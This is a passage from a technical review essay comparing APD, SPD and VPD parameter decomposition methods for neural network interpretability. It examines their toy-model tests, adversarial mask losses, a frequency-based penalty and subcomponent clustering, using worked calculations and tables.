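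To compare the subcomponents with the target model, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributes to each function:

contribution of neuron n to function i = (weight from input i to n) × (weight from n to output i)

They then replaced the first factor with the weight in the best-matching subcomponent of the input matrix and kept the whole output matrix for the second. The resulting contributions closely matched the original ones for all 100 functions and shrank less than APD's.

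This match is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the two papers measured contributions differently. Braun and colleagues took both factors from a single APD component, so if both halves of a component were 10% too small, its contribution came out 19% too small. For SPD, only the first factor can shrink in this way. Second, a subcomponent that responds to one input, and passes it on as the input matrix does, will automatically match the target model's contributions. The comparison therefore shows that SPD split the input matrix by input, but it can't show whether the network's computation divides in the same way.

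A reader raised a related objection in the online discussion of the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues. The model stores its 100 inputs along 100 directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and none of these directions is a linear combination of the others. The input matrix can therefore always be split into 100 rank-one pieces that each respond to exactly one input, whatever the network does afterwards. Since few inputs are active at once, the importance penalty will favour this split. One of SPD's developers accepted the algebra but replied that the trained network may not separate the inputs perfectly, because their directions are not orthogonal. The developer agreed, though, that overlaps this small, typically about 0.03, are unlikely to matter much.

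SPD could not have found more than 100 subcomponents in any matrix of the one-layer model, because Bushnaq and colleagues gave it exactly 100 for each. This limit matters less for the output matrix, where SPD used only half of the 100.

### Why the expected answer changed

APD also split the output matrix into 100 pieces that roughly correspond to the 100 functions, and Braun and colleagues counted this as a success. Bushnaq and colleagues now regard the split as a mistake caused by a poorly chosen k.

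They do not work through how k would cause this, but a short calculation supports their explanation. Suppose the whole output matrix were one APD component. An input would need that component whenever any function is active, which happens for 63% of inputs. It would also need one component per active function, and on average one function is active. The average is therefore 1.63 components per input, but k was 1.28. A batch of 2,048 inputs would have needed about 3,350 components, and APD could select only 2,621. Putting a slice of the output matrix into each function's component avoids the shortage.

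A larger k might not have been enough, though. An input with one active function needs a total rank of 2 if each component holds its own slice of the output matrix, but 51 if the matrix stays whole, so APD's simplicity loss also favours splitting it. Only a worse reconstruction could count against the split.

Bushnaq and colleagues prefer SPD's answer because they think it reconstructs the target model's computation more cleanly, and because SPD's masks don't show the secondary functions that some APD components had partly taken on. They also say it agrees better with a theory of computation in superposition that they had not yet published, which is the only one of these reasons that doesn't come from SPD's own output. In the discussion of their SPD paper, the developer who considered separate readouts too noisy said that an earlier theoretical construction had overlooked this problem until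 Linda Linsefors pointed it out.

So there was a reason to change the expected answer, and the new answer may well be right. But Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure what to expect from the output matrix, so it was not a test with a known solution when they ran it. The result shows that APD and SPD disagree, and it gives some grounds for siding with SPD.

### More layers, and the effect of the random seed

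In both input matrices of the two-layer model, SPD again found one subcomponent for each of the 100 functions. The two output matrices together contained 50 subcomponents that were all important for every function, and Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these as one block spanning both layers. An input with one active function therefore needs 52 subcomponents, one from each input matrix and 50 from the output matrices.

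The three-layer model has 17 neurons per layer and computes 102 functions. SPD found the same pattern, with a subcomponent per function in all three input matrices and a joint output block of rank 51. The number of subcomponents is better evidence in the two-layer and three-layer models than in the one-layer model, because SPD had ample room to find too many. It started with 400 per matrix in the two-layer model and 500 in the three-layer model.

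In the two-layer model, the neurons' contributions were slightly larger in the subcomponents than in the target model. The one-layer and three-layer models did not show this skew. Bushnaq and colleagues say they do not understand it and suggest that their settings may have been poor.

Sensitivity to random seeds is a bigger problem for the claim that SPD is more reliable. Bushnaq and colleagues note that SPD's results for the two- and three-layer models depend on the seed, possibly because some runs start from an unfavourable point. They give no success rate, so a reader cannot tell whether SPD usually works on these models. APD's difficulties with the three-layer model show only that SPD can reach decompositions that APD could not.

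The claim that SPD needed less tuning is also hard to check, because neither paper reports how many settings were tried. SPD's importance penalty still had different coefficients and exponents for different models. The three-layer model needed larger importance networks, with 128 hidden neurons each instead of 16, and Bushnaq and colleagues trained it for 200,000 steps, though it converged after about 70,000. They could judge each setting by whether it produced the mechanisms they expected, which isn't possible when a network's mechanisms are unknown.

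The same group designed both methods and all the test networks except the superposition model, which came from Elhage and colleagues. Because APD was their own method, they had every opportunity to tune it well, but they were also choosing tests for its replacement. A comparison by an outside group, with the same tuning budget for both methods and many seeds, would give much stronger evidence than the published scores.

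### Does the compressed computation model compute in superposition?

The compressed computation model was meant to show that a decomposition method can separate functions when a network computes more of them than it has neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2025) argues that the model probably doesn't compute more functions than it has neurons. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the APD paper, supervised the work.

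Their argument starts from the random directions that represent the 100 inputs. Because these directions overlap slightly, the connection that bypasses the neurons adds a little of every other input to each output. The correct outputs contain no such mixture, so the neurons have to cancel it as well as compute the ReLU functions. In effect, their task is

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M holds the small corrections. Nobody put M there on purpose.

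The evidence that the model computes 100 functions was that it beats a naive solution, in which each of its 50 neurons computes one function perfectly and the network ignores the other 50 functions. The naive solution has an average squared error of 1/12 (about 0.083) per active input, and the trained network reaches about 0.06. Bhagat and colleagues found that this advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point, and vanished when they removed M. When they continued training a network without the M it had been trained with, its error rose at once to the naive level or above, so M did more than help the optimiser find a good solution. The neurons' directions lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M, which suggests that the network uses its neurons to approximate the mixing matrix.

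SPD's decomposition could still be correct despite this, because SPD is supposed to find whatever mechanisms a network has, and this network may use a different set of weights for each input. But M is a linear map that acts on all inputs at once. If much of what the network does is fit M, we can no longer safely assume that it has one mechanism per ReLU function. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out how the network operates, so there is no established alternative. The two- and three-layer models have the same random directions and bypass connections, so they probably have the same problem.

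The superposition models, with and without the identity matrix, are therefore the tests whose correct answers are most certain. SPD does well on them, but they contain at most 40 features and show superposition only in how a network stores features. They don't test SPD on a network that computes more functions than it has neurons.

### A replacement with a better-known solution

A modified version of the model may fill this gap. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the bypass connection, which sets M to zero. With the usual squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the other 50. Following a suggestion by Bushnaq, they then trained it on the fourth power of the error. This penalises a few large errors much more heavily, so ignoring 50 functions leads to a high loss.

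The new network computes all 100 functions about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across functions, divided by the mean error, is 0 if all functions are computed equally well and 1 if half are perfect and the other half are equally bad. This ratio was 0.999 with the squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with every higher power tested.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. The network assigns each input a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. The output matrix then identifies the input from the active neurons. When they moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another input's code of the same length, the network's largest output was always the one for the second input. A simplified network with the same codes and only three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's error, compared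 with about 28 times for the naive solution.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim propose this network as a ground truth for APD and SPD and plan to test both methods on it. It should be a much better test of whether a method recovers the codes. But its 100 inputs are also linearly independent, so splitting the input matrix by input will again be easy.

The number of mechanisms in the output matrix may stay controversial. The matrix is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, the closest thing to an inverse that a matrix of this shape can have. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes this as a linear readout, which fits the view that the matrix is one mechanism. But each output depends mainly on the five to seven neurons in its own code, so one could also describe the matrix as 100 separate readouts. The description SPD returns may depend on how large the importance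 penalty is relative to the small errors that overlapping codes cause.

In the discussion of SPD, the reader raised a harder test for the input matrix, a layer that recognises more known pairs of words than its input has dimensions. The directions for the pairs could not all be linearly independent, so the easy split would not work. The developer initially thought that SPD should still find one subcomponent of the input matrix for each pair, active only for that pair. None of the toy models in the SPD paper tests this prediction.

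## Can a subcomponent pass as unneeded when it is not?

In SPD, a subcomponent can end up with an importance of 0 even though some permitted combination without it ruins the output. SPD's reconstruction losses average over random combinations, and Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned in the SPD paper that random draws check every combination "with some probability". But a harmful combination that is almost never drawn adds almost nothing to the average, so it does little to stop the importance penalty from lowering the subcomponent's importance to 0.

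### A neuron that random masks rarely turn on

Take a neuron that computes ReLU(θx), with θ = −2 and x = 1, so that its output is 0. Split the weight into A = 1 and B = −3. With masks, the neuron computes

ReLU(m_A − 3·m_B)

If both importances are 0, each mask is a random number between 0 and 1. The neuron turns on only when A's mask is more than three times B's. This happens in one draw out of six, and usually the output is small even then. Averaging over all draws gives

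mean output = ∫₀¹ (m_A²/6) dm_A = 1/18

mean squared error = ∫₀¹ (m_A³/9) dm_A = 1/36

The worst permitted masks are 1 for A and 0 for B. They give an output of 1, so the worst squared error is 36 times the average.

The exact importances for this input are 0 for A and 1/3 for B, because B at a third of its strength is just enough to cancel A. Suppose A and B stay fixed and the penalty has p = 1 and β = 0.01. Minimising the mean squared error plus the penalty gives B an importance of only 0.24. The mean squared error is then only 0.00025, but the masks can still produce an output of 0.29. If we instead minimise the worst squared error plus the same penalty, B's importance is 0.333 and the largest output the masks can produce is 0.002.

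B's importance falls to 0 only if β exceeds 0.31 with the average error, or 6 with the worst error. So for a single neuron like this one, the penalty must be unusually strong before B passes as completely unneeded.

### Why the gap grows with the number of subcomponents

Subcomponents can more easily pass as unneeded when there are many of them. Suppose 500 subcomponents each add 0.01 to an output and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Removing all 1,000 together leaves the output unchanged, but removing any one alone changes it slightly, so each has an importance of 1 under the strict definition.

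If their importances are 0 instead, random masks produce a typical error of only 0.09, because most of the changes cancel. The worst masks keep every positive contribution and remove every negative one, for an error of 5. In general, with N subcomponents that each contribute ε or −ε in equal numbers, the squared errors are

average over random masks = Nε²/12

worst case = (Nε/2)²

The worst case is 3N times the average, or 3,000 times in this example. Drawing more masks doesn't solve the problem, because the chance that one draw puts the masks of all positive subcomponents above 0.5 and the masks of all negative ones below 0.5 is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

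The penalty can exploit this gap much more easily than with the single neuron. With p = 1 and the average error, all thousand importances fall to 0 once β exceeds about 0.000017. With the worst error, they stay above 0 until β exceeds 0.05.

### Masks chosen to do the most damage

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues write that random masks were enough for many toy models, but that several problems appeared when they moved to language models. They conclude that they had underestimated the importance of worst-case masks. VPD therefore adds an adversarial reconstruction loss:

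L_adversarial = max_r D( f(x | W), f(x | W′(x, r)) )

The masks still follow m = g + (1 − g)r, but an optimiser now sets the sources r to maximise the error.

VPD also lets this optimiser mask the remainder of each weight matrix, which is the target matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. The remainder always has an importance of 0. If it contained weights that the network needed, removing it would increase the loss, so training discourages the decomposition from leaving them there.

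Finding the exact maximum would take too much computation, so VPD uses projected gradient ascent. At each update, the optimiser calculates how the error changes with each source and moves the source a little in the direction that increases the error. If the source falls below 0 or rises above 1, the optimiser resets it to that limit.

In the two-component neuron with both importances at 0, the masks equal the sources. If the sources start at 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, the output is 0.3, and the squared error has a gradient of 0.6 for A and −1.8 for B. Gradient ascent raises A's source and lowers B's until they reach 1 and 0, the worst masks. But if both sources start at 0.5, the neuron is off, both gradients are 0 and the sources never change. Gradient ascent therefore has some of the same trouble with inactive neurons as APD's attributions. The error it finds is a lower bound on the worst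 error, so a low value could mean either a good decomposition or a failed search.

Bushnaq and colleagues keep the random masks alongside the adversarial ones and weight the two losses equally. The random masks mainly stop the optimisation from stalling early in training. They also prevent it from improving the worst case at the expense of ordinary combinations.

### Training and evaluation use different adversaries

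A new search for every batch would take a lot of compute, so during training VPD keeps its sources from one step to the next and updates them three times per step. The evaluation starts a new search for each batch and runs many more updates.

| | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Sources for each subcomponent | One for every text and token position in the batch | One for the whole batch |
| Starting point | Values from the previous batch | New values |
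| Updates per batch | 3 | 20 to 320 in the tests below |

A training batch has 64 texts of 512 tokens, so there are about 1.3 billion sources. Each position has its own sources, but the text there changes with every batch. The optimiser's learning rate is 0.01, so the three updates per batch typically move a source by about 0.03, and a source needs more than 30 batches to go from 0 to 1. The sources should therefore mostly reveal flaws that recur across many texts.

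Bushnaq and colleagues regard this scheme as efficient but not principled. VPD's main optimiser might trap the sources at a point where they no longer expose serious errors, and the training loss would then be misleadingly low. Evaluating with new sources guards against this.

At the end of the main VPD run, the divergence from the target model was 0.24 under random masks, 0.57 under the persistent adversary, and 0.93 under the new adversary used for evaluation. Some of the difference between the last two may arise because VPD masks only a random selection of the weight matrices at each training step.

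### Does the adversarial loss help?

As a control, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same language model without the adversarial loss, then compared the two decompositions at different values of the source r. Adding the adversarial loss improved the cross-entropy, which measures how well the masked model predicts the next token, and helped most when r was small.

When r is small, the masks are close to the importances, so the network runs with most of its supposedly unneeded subcomponents removed. Random masks probably miss this case because they vary independently. With 10,000 unneeded subcomponents, the average source in a random draw is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51, so about half of their total strength stays in the network. But a researcher who wants to explain an output with only the important subcomponents needs the network to work when r is 0.

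The control run is direct evidence that the adversarial loss helps, but the comparison may not be completely even. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the two configurations as otherwise identical. If that includes the loss coefficients, removing the adversarial loss also halved the total weight on reconstruction, which made the importance penalty relatively stronger. A second control with double the weight on the random-mask loss would separate the effect of the adversarial loss from the effect of this change in weighting.

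The main run is still far from robust to every permitted combination of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues attacked it on a batch of 128 texts, with one source per subcomponent for the whole batch, and measured the KL divergence from the target model:

| Attack steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps, the masked model is therefore worse than uniform guessing, so it must be giving extremely low probabilities to tokens that are likely under the target model. At 20 steps, however, the text it generates is not entirely nonsensical.

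The divergence is still rising at 320 steps, so the true worst case could be higher. These attacks use only masks that the importances permit, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents drastically affect the output, even after training with an adversary.

### Small explanations that pass the random test

Bushnaq and colleagues compared three kinds of masks on a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With each kind of mask, they froze the subcomponents and trained new importances for this prediction, keeping as few subcomponents as possible. They then tested each result with four steps of gradient ascent.

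| Masks used to choose the subcomponents | Number kept | "her" under random masks | "her" under adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The importances themselves | 6 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The set of six does very well under random masks, but four steps of gradient ascent destroy the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that these six subcomponents are enough to make "her" likely but do not suppress other pathways that predict different words. The set of 14 fails the same attack, even though its training included random masks. This is one example, but they report that sets chosen with random masks alone often failed in this way.

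The difference between 6 and 150 is partly due to the penalty coefficient, which was 1.0 for the smallest set and 0.09 for the largest. The coefficients were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05, for a prompt in which the model has to close an angle bracket. Training that used the importances as masks kept 14 subcomponents, while training that included adversarial masks kept 158. The smaller set again failed completely under adversarial masking.

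In the bracket example, removing a group of layer-1 attention subcomponents from the target model lowers the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so the prediction depends on them. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same group from the set of 158 and used the importances as masks, the probability stayed at about 1.000. Under adversarial masks it fell to 0.021. Here the adversarial test detects the dependence found by ablating the target model, while the test that uses importances as masks misses it.

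Bushnaq and colleagues also note that sets chosen without an adversary often predict the right token more reliably than the target model does, and they take this as a sign that the sets are unfaithful. This is weaker evidence, because the loss rewards giving the token a high probability rather than matching the target model's probability. The set of 150 also raises the probability of "her" to 1.000 when its importances are used as masks.

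### Why complete robustness would be too much to ask

A network in superposition can contain more circuits than neurons, with only a few in use on any one input. The unused circuits still add a little interference to the output. In theoretical models of such networks, the interference stays small because the contributions are uncorrelated and mostly cancel. An unrestricted adversary could remove only the unused circuits that push the output down, so that the interference from the rest would add up and change the output.

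To prevent this, VPD would have to mark all these circuits as important on every input, which would make the explanation of each input very long. Bushnaq and colleagues would prefer to call the circuits unneeded because the network isn't really using them.

The arithmetic is the same as for the thousand small contributions above, where removing only the negative ones produced an error of 5. Whether this is a flaw in the decomposition depends on whether the same masks also damage other inputs. They will if the same subcomponents push the output up on every input, but they will have little effect on other inputs if the signs vary at random.

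Bushnaq and colleagues want the adversary to find systematic flaws in the decomposition and ignore random interference. Their example is an edit that removes a model's knowledge of biology by masking subcomponents that matter only for biology. The same mask applies to every text the model reads. It is very unlikely to match the random interference on an unrelated text, and if it did, it would damage the model's output only on that text. But a systematic flaw could make the edit damage the output on many texts unrelated to biology.

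The evaluation therefore uses the same sources for the whole batch. The table gives the typical error in the idealised example with a thousand contributions of 0.01, both with fixed signs and with signs shuffled independently for each input.

| Choice of masks | Signs fixed | Signs shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Worst for each input separately | 5 | 5 |
| Worst single choice for 128 inputs | 5 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
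| Worst single choice for a very large number of inputs | 5 | 0.16 |

Random masks give the same small error in both columns, and adversarial masks chosen separately for each input give the same large error in both. The error differs between the systematic flaw and the noise only when inputs share masks, which is a good reason to require sharing.

### Is sharing a principled place to draw the line?

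The table also shows no natural cut-off for the restriction. With 128 inputs, the adversary can still raise the noise to more than three times the level it reaches with a very large number of inputs. The measured robustness of a decomposition therefore depends partly on the batch size and the number of attack steps. Bushnaq and colleagues say they would ideally use the same sources for the entire dataset, but this would take too much computation during training.

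Bushnaq and colleagues' attack on the language model applied each source across 128 texts of 512 positions, or 65,536 positions in total, and only about 10,000 subcomponents were live. With the same ratio of inputs to contributions, an adversary in the idealised example could raise the noise by at most about 40% above the table's last row. This suggests that much of the divergence of 40.2 comes from systematic flaws. The inference is tentative, because positions in the same text are not independent and errors in a real network can grow from layer to layer. But it is consistent with their suspicion that a substantially more robust decomposition is possible.

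The composition of the batch matters too. Interference that looks random across all text may have a consistent sign within computer code, for example, so a batch of code could reveal a flaw that a mixed batch would not. Rare failures can also barely change the average, since a divergence of 10 at one position in a thousand adds only 0.01 to it.

Sharing is impossible when the analysis concerns a single prompt, as in the princess example. There, Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary choose masks only for the subcomponents that the original importance function had marked as live on that prompt, and gave the others random masks. This avoids the interference problem, but if the importance function has wrongly given a subcomponent an importance of 0, this adversary cannot expose the mistake.

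Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest starting from the ablations people might actually perform and the data on which those people care about the result. On this view, the unused circuits are slightly involved in computing the output, and leaving them out makes the description a little less faithful but much shorter.

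I think this is a better criterion than a fixed number of attack steps because it tests whether a decomposition works for its intended use.

One such use is combining explanations, which only works if the subcomponents that matter for one input are harmless on another. Bushnaq and colleagues propose an adversary that targets these combinations by searching among sums of the subcomponents that are important for other inputs in the batch, but they have not yet reported results for it.

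### What an importance learned from random masks can tell us

With random masks alone, an importance of 0 shows only that removing a subcomponent does little harm in typical combinations. Removing all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once, or a deliberately chosen group of them, could still do harm. The penalty also pushes importances down wherever the average error allows it, so the number of subcomponents an input seems to need is likely to be too low.

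This matters more for networks whose mechanisms are unknown than for SPD's results on toy models, where researchers could compare the subcomponents with known mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that no earlier application of SPD had measured reconstruction under adversarial masks, including *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, which applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

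This is also why Bushnaq and colleagues doubt the results of older methods that learn masks. The mathematical reason for concern is general, but they demonstrated it on a few prompts in one four-layer model, using a decomposition and an attack they designed themselves. Other groups could test the claim without retraining by freezing the importances or masks they have already published and running a new adversary against them.

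## Should the penalty count only active pieces, or also how often each is used?

The importance-minimality loss adds up importances separately at each token position, so it ignores how often each subcomponent is important across the data. While developing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues realised that the loss therefore does not favour separating two unrelated mechanisms that fit into one rank-one matrix. The loss also penalises high-rank mechanisms too heavily, because it counts a mechanism of rank 50 fifty times whenever the network needs it for an input. VPD addresses the first problem with an extra penalty during training, and the second by grouping subcomponents after training.

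### How two mechanisms fit into one subcomponent

Suppose a weight matrix passes one number h to two neurons, with weights 1 and −1, so they compute ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The first neuron is active only when h is positive, and the second only when h is negative. Later layers may use the two neurons for unrelated purposes. A decomposition could put the two weights in separate subcomponents or keep them both in one, since a single-column matrix has rank one. Any nonzero h needs exactly one subcomponent either way, so a penalty that counts only active subcomponents is the same for both decompositions.

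Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some VPD decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to be involved in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along the direction the subcomponent reads and the other when they pointed strongly against it.

More generally, two rank-one matrices add up to another rank-one matrix if they read from the same direction or write to the same direction. Splitting such a sum never lowers the plain penalty, and merging the parts lowers it if both matter at some positions. Say mechanisms A and B each matter at 256 positions in a batch, including 10 where both matter. The plain penalty then counts 502 positions for a merged subcomponent and 256 + 256 = 512 for separate ones.

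Ping-pong superposition, described in the forum post *Ping pong computation in superposition*, takes this much further. The network stores many circuits but runs only one at a time. Each layer contains blocks of neurons, and the input specifies two blocks, which together identify a circuit. The network loads its data into the first block, and a large negative bias switches off every block in the next layer except the second of these two. The weights between the two blocks carry out one step of the circuit, and the data then returns to the first block for the next step. The circuits don't interfere with each other because the bias completely silences all the other blocks.

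Bushnaq and colleagues' example of 64 rank-one circuits in layers 21 neurons wide is a version of this construction. Groups of eight circuits share the same origin or target neurons. If each block is a single neuron, for example, the eight circuits that start at the same neuron use eight weights in the same column of the weight matrix. That column has rank one, so a single subcomponent can cover all eight circuits. The matrix can be split into 8 of these merged subcomponents or 64 separate ones. The plain penalty is 1 either way, because each input needs only one subcomponent.

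The forum post says the construction does not directly extend to networks that run several circuits at once, as one would expect a language model to do. The construction therefore proves that the loophole exists, but not that it is common.

### A penalty that grows faster than use

To break up such subcomponents, VPD adds a frequency-minimality loss:

n_c = Σ |g_c|^p, summed over all positions in the batch

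L_frequency = (1/N) · Σ_c n_c · log₂(1 + n_c)

N is the number of positions in the batch, and the second sum covers the subcomponents of every matrix. If all importances are 0 or 1, n_c is the number of positions where subcomponent c is important. The plain penalty is then (1/N) · Σ_c n_c, so the new loss multiplies each count by roughly its own logarithm. One subcomponent that is important at half of the positions therefore adds more to the loss than two that are each important at a quarter of them.

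In the main VPD run, the frequency loss had half the coefficient of the plain penalty. Before the division by N, a subcomponent with count n therefore costs n + 0.5 · n · log₂(1 + n) in units of the plain penalty. For A and B, this reverses the preference:

| | Plain count | With the frequency term |
|---|---|---|
| One merged subcomponent | 502 | about 2,755 |
| Two separate subcomponents | 512 | about 2,561 |

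Keeping the subcomponents separate gives a lower penalty than merging them as long as A and B share no more than 41 of their 256 positions. With more overlap, merging again gives the lower penalty.

In the ping-pong network, the 64 separate subcomponents now have a lower penalty than the 8 merged ones. If all circuits run equally often in a batch of 32,768 positions, the penalty per position is 5.5 with the separate subcomponents, down from 7.0 with the merged ones.

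This calculation is the same whether or not A and B are related. Suppose a neuron responds in the same way to question marks and exclamation marks, but reads them along separate directions. The two marks rarely occur at the same position, so the frequency term favours splitting the neuron's two input weights, even though one could reasonably call them a single mechanism that detects the end of a sentence.

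The reconstruction losses limit this splitting, because each piece must be removable wherever its importance is 0. In the main run, the frequency term did not split every common mechanism: in the second attention layer, one query subcomponent was still important at 96.7% of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8%.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that too low a coefficient on the frequency loss tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with too many unrelated roles. They list a control run without the adversarial loss but none without the frequency loss, so it is hard to tell how much the frequency loss improved the language-model decomposition. They still warned the model that labelled the subcomponents that positive and negative activations could correspond to two distinct roles.

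### Why a logarithm?

Many penalties grow slightly faster than use, and Bushnaq and colleagues chose this one largely by trial and error. They also give an argument for it based on how precisely each subcomponent has to be stored.

A computer stores numbers with a limited number of bits, b, which causes a rounding error of about δ = a₁ · 2^(−b). The argument assumes that this error does no harm at positions where the subcomponent is unimportant, and increases the KL divergence by about a₂ · δ^q at each position where it is important. Here a₁ and a₂ are constants, and q is a whole number. If n positions need the subcomponent, the total increase stays below a limit ε when

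n · a₂ · (a₁ · 2^(−b))^q < ε

Solving for b gives

b > (1/q) · log₂ n + (1/q) · log₂(a₂/ε) + log₂ a₁

Only the first term depends on how often the network uses the subcomponent. With q = 2, for example, a subcomponent needs one more bit of precision each time its count quadruples. Describing the subcomponent separately at each of its n positions multiplies the number of bits by n, so the total includes a term proportional to n · log₂ n, which is the form of the frequency loss.

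The argument assumes that a rounding error does about the same harm for every subcomponent and every position, which is unlikely in a real network. It also counts a subcomponent's bits again at every position that uses it. This makes sense if each position's explanation has to be complete on its own. But if the full list of subcomponents were sent once, the bits for extra precision would be counted only once, and their number would grow with log₂ n instead of n · log₂ n.

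Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that the frequency loss is the best choice. It fixes one way in which rank fails to measure how much a subcomponent computes, and they think there may be others they haven't identified.

### The cost depends on the batch size

The logarithm applies to a count within the batch, so a larger batch raises the penalty per use for the same subcomponent. The table gives the combined penalty per use as a multiple of the plain penalty. The second column uses the main run's batch size.

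| How often the subcomponent is important | 64 texts of 512 tokens | 8 texts of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| 10% of positions | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| 1% of positions | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.1% of positions | 3.5 | 2.2 |

For all but very rare subcomponents, doubling the batch size adds about 0.5 to the penalty for each use. This has almost the same effect as raising the plain penalty's coefficient by half, from 0.0002 to 0.0003. Using VPD's coefficients with a different batch size therefore changes how strongly the loss penalises active subcomponents.

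This dependence arises because the limit ε applies to the total error over the whole batch. If it applied to the average error per position instead, the required precision would depend on the fraction of positions that need the subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the difference between the two versions, a term in log₂ N, can be absorbed into the plain penalty. However, the plain penalty's coefficient then has to change with the batch size to keep the total the same.

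The frequency loss also makes up more of the total than one would expect from its coefficient. At the end of the main run, the combined penalty was 1,102 per position before multiplication by 0.0002, and an average of 205 subcomponents had nonzero importance. The combined penalty for each of these subcomponents was therefore at least five times the plain penalty on average, and most of the pressure towards fewer subcomponents came from the frequency loss.

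### A mechanism of rank 50 costs fifty times as much

The plain penalty already favours splitting the rank-50 output matrix of the compressed computation model into pieces that fewer inputs need. The frequency term can strengthen this incentive. In the one-layer model, 63% of inputs need the output matrix, while each of the 100 functions is active on only 1% of inputs. With a batch of 2,048 inputs and the weight of 0.5 from the main VPD run, the penalty would be about 309 for the whole matrix on each input that needs it, and about 3.2 for a piece that served just one function. For an input with one active function, the whole matrix would therefore incur about 96 times the penalty of the single piece, compared with 50 times under the plain penalty. The frequency term, which helps to separate two small mechanisms, thus also adds pressure to split a large one that the network uses often.

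### Grouping subcomponents by description length

VPD has a separate clustering step that can put the pieces of a larger mechanism back together after training. It first rounds importances above 0.01 up to 1 and all others down to 0. A group of subcomponents counts as important at a position if any of its members does. The cost of a grouping is

L_MDL = Σ_i s_i · (log₂ k + α · r_i)

where k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of positions at which group i is important, and r_i is the group's total rank across all its matrices. This is the same trade-off as in APD's formula, with α again setting the cost of rank.

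Bushnaq and colleagues explain the two terms by imagining two readers. The first already has the full dictionary of groups, so each position's explanation only needs to identify the groups in use, at log₂ k bits each. The second wants to understand a single position and has no dictionary, so the explanation must include the matrices themselves, and its length grows with their rank. A larger α gives more weight to the second reader.

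With 10,000 groups and α = 1, putting 50 subcomponents that are always important together into one group reduces the bits needed per use from about 714 to 63.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups to minimise an objective. Always choosing the merge that gives the lowest objective could leave it with a poor grouping, so it chooses at random, strongly favouring merges that give low values. It picks the best merge about 18% of the time and one of the five best about 63% of the time. It continues until everything is in one group, then goes back to the point where further merges stopped reducing the objective.

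For two subcomponents that are equally common, Bushnaq and colleagues derive a simple rule. If q is now the fraction of one's important positions at which the other is important too, merging lowers the cost when

α < q/(1 − q) · (log₂ k)/2

With 10,000 groups, this gives the following minimum overlaps:

| α | Overlap needed for a merge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 60 | 90% |

A and B from the earlier example share 10 of 256 positions, or 4%, so they would stay separate unless α were below 0.27. But with α = 1, two subcomponents that coincide only one time in seven would count as one mechanism. The components therefore depend heavily on α, which Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune carefully. They made little use of these groups because most subcomponents were understandable on their own.

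The clustering also compares importances only at the same token position. An induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by attending to the earlier occurrence, may use its query weights at one position and its key weights at another. The algorithm could then fail to group them together.

### Are there better ways to group?

The clustering formula groups subcomponents by coactivation, meaning how often they are important at the same time. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, tested three versions of coactivation against seven other measures, including controls that should carry no information about the groups. The report wrongly expands VPD as "variational" parameter decomposition, and it is not an independent check of VPD because Goodfire published it. However, Mayner had predicted that coactivation would do worse than Fisher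 cosine, a measure based on how subcomponents affect the output.

The test used 20 published decompositions of compressed computation models, 15 from SPD and 5 from VPD, and changed only the measure. The scores below are averages of the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. K-FAC and Fisher cosine both use gradients, but K-FAC also uses incoming activations.

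| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Coactivation, unrounded importances | 0.992 |
| Coactivation, rounded at 0.1 | 0.976 |
| Coactivation, rounded at 0.01 | 0.761 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 |

VPD's default threshold of 0.01 had the lowest average of the three coactivation measures, although the difference is uncertain. This suggests that very small importances can add false coincidences and that VPD's clustering might work better without rounding or with a higher threshold.

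These models are an easy test for coactivation, though. In the multi-layer networks, each correct group contains the subcomponents from different layers that respond to the same input. Those subcomponents should be important on nearly the same inputs, so counting how often they are important together will find them. The test also excluded all ten output matrices from the VPD models because they failed a quality check, so its VPD results don't show whether coactivation can reassemble a high-rank mechanism.

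On a different benchmark of 27 decompositions whose correct groups were known by construction, coactivation did no better than chance, while Fisher cosine scored 0.36. Mayner treats this result as diagnostic because coactivation carried no usable signal there. That is a fair reason not to conclude that Fisher cosine is better overall, but a researcher with an unfamiliar network may not know in advance whether coactivation will carry a usable signal.

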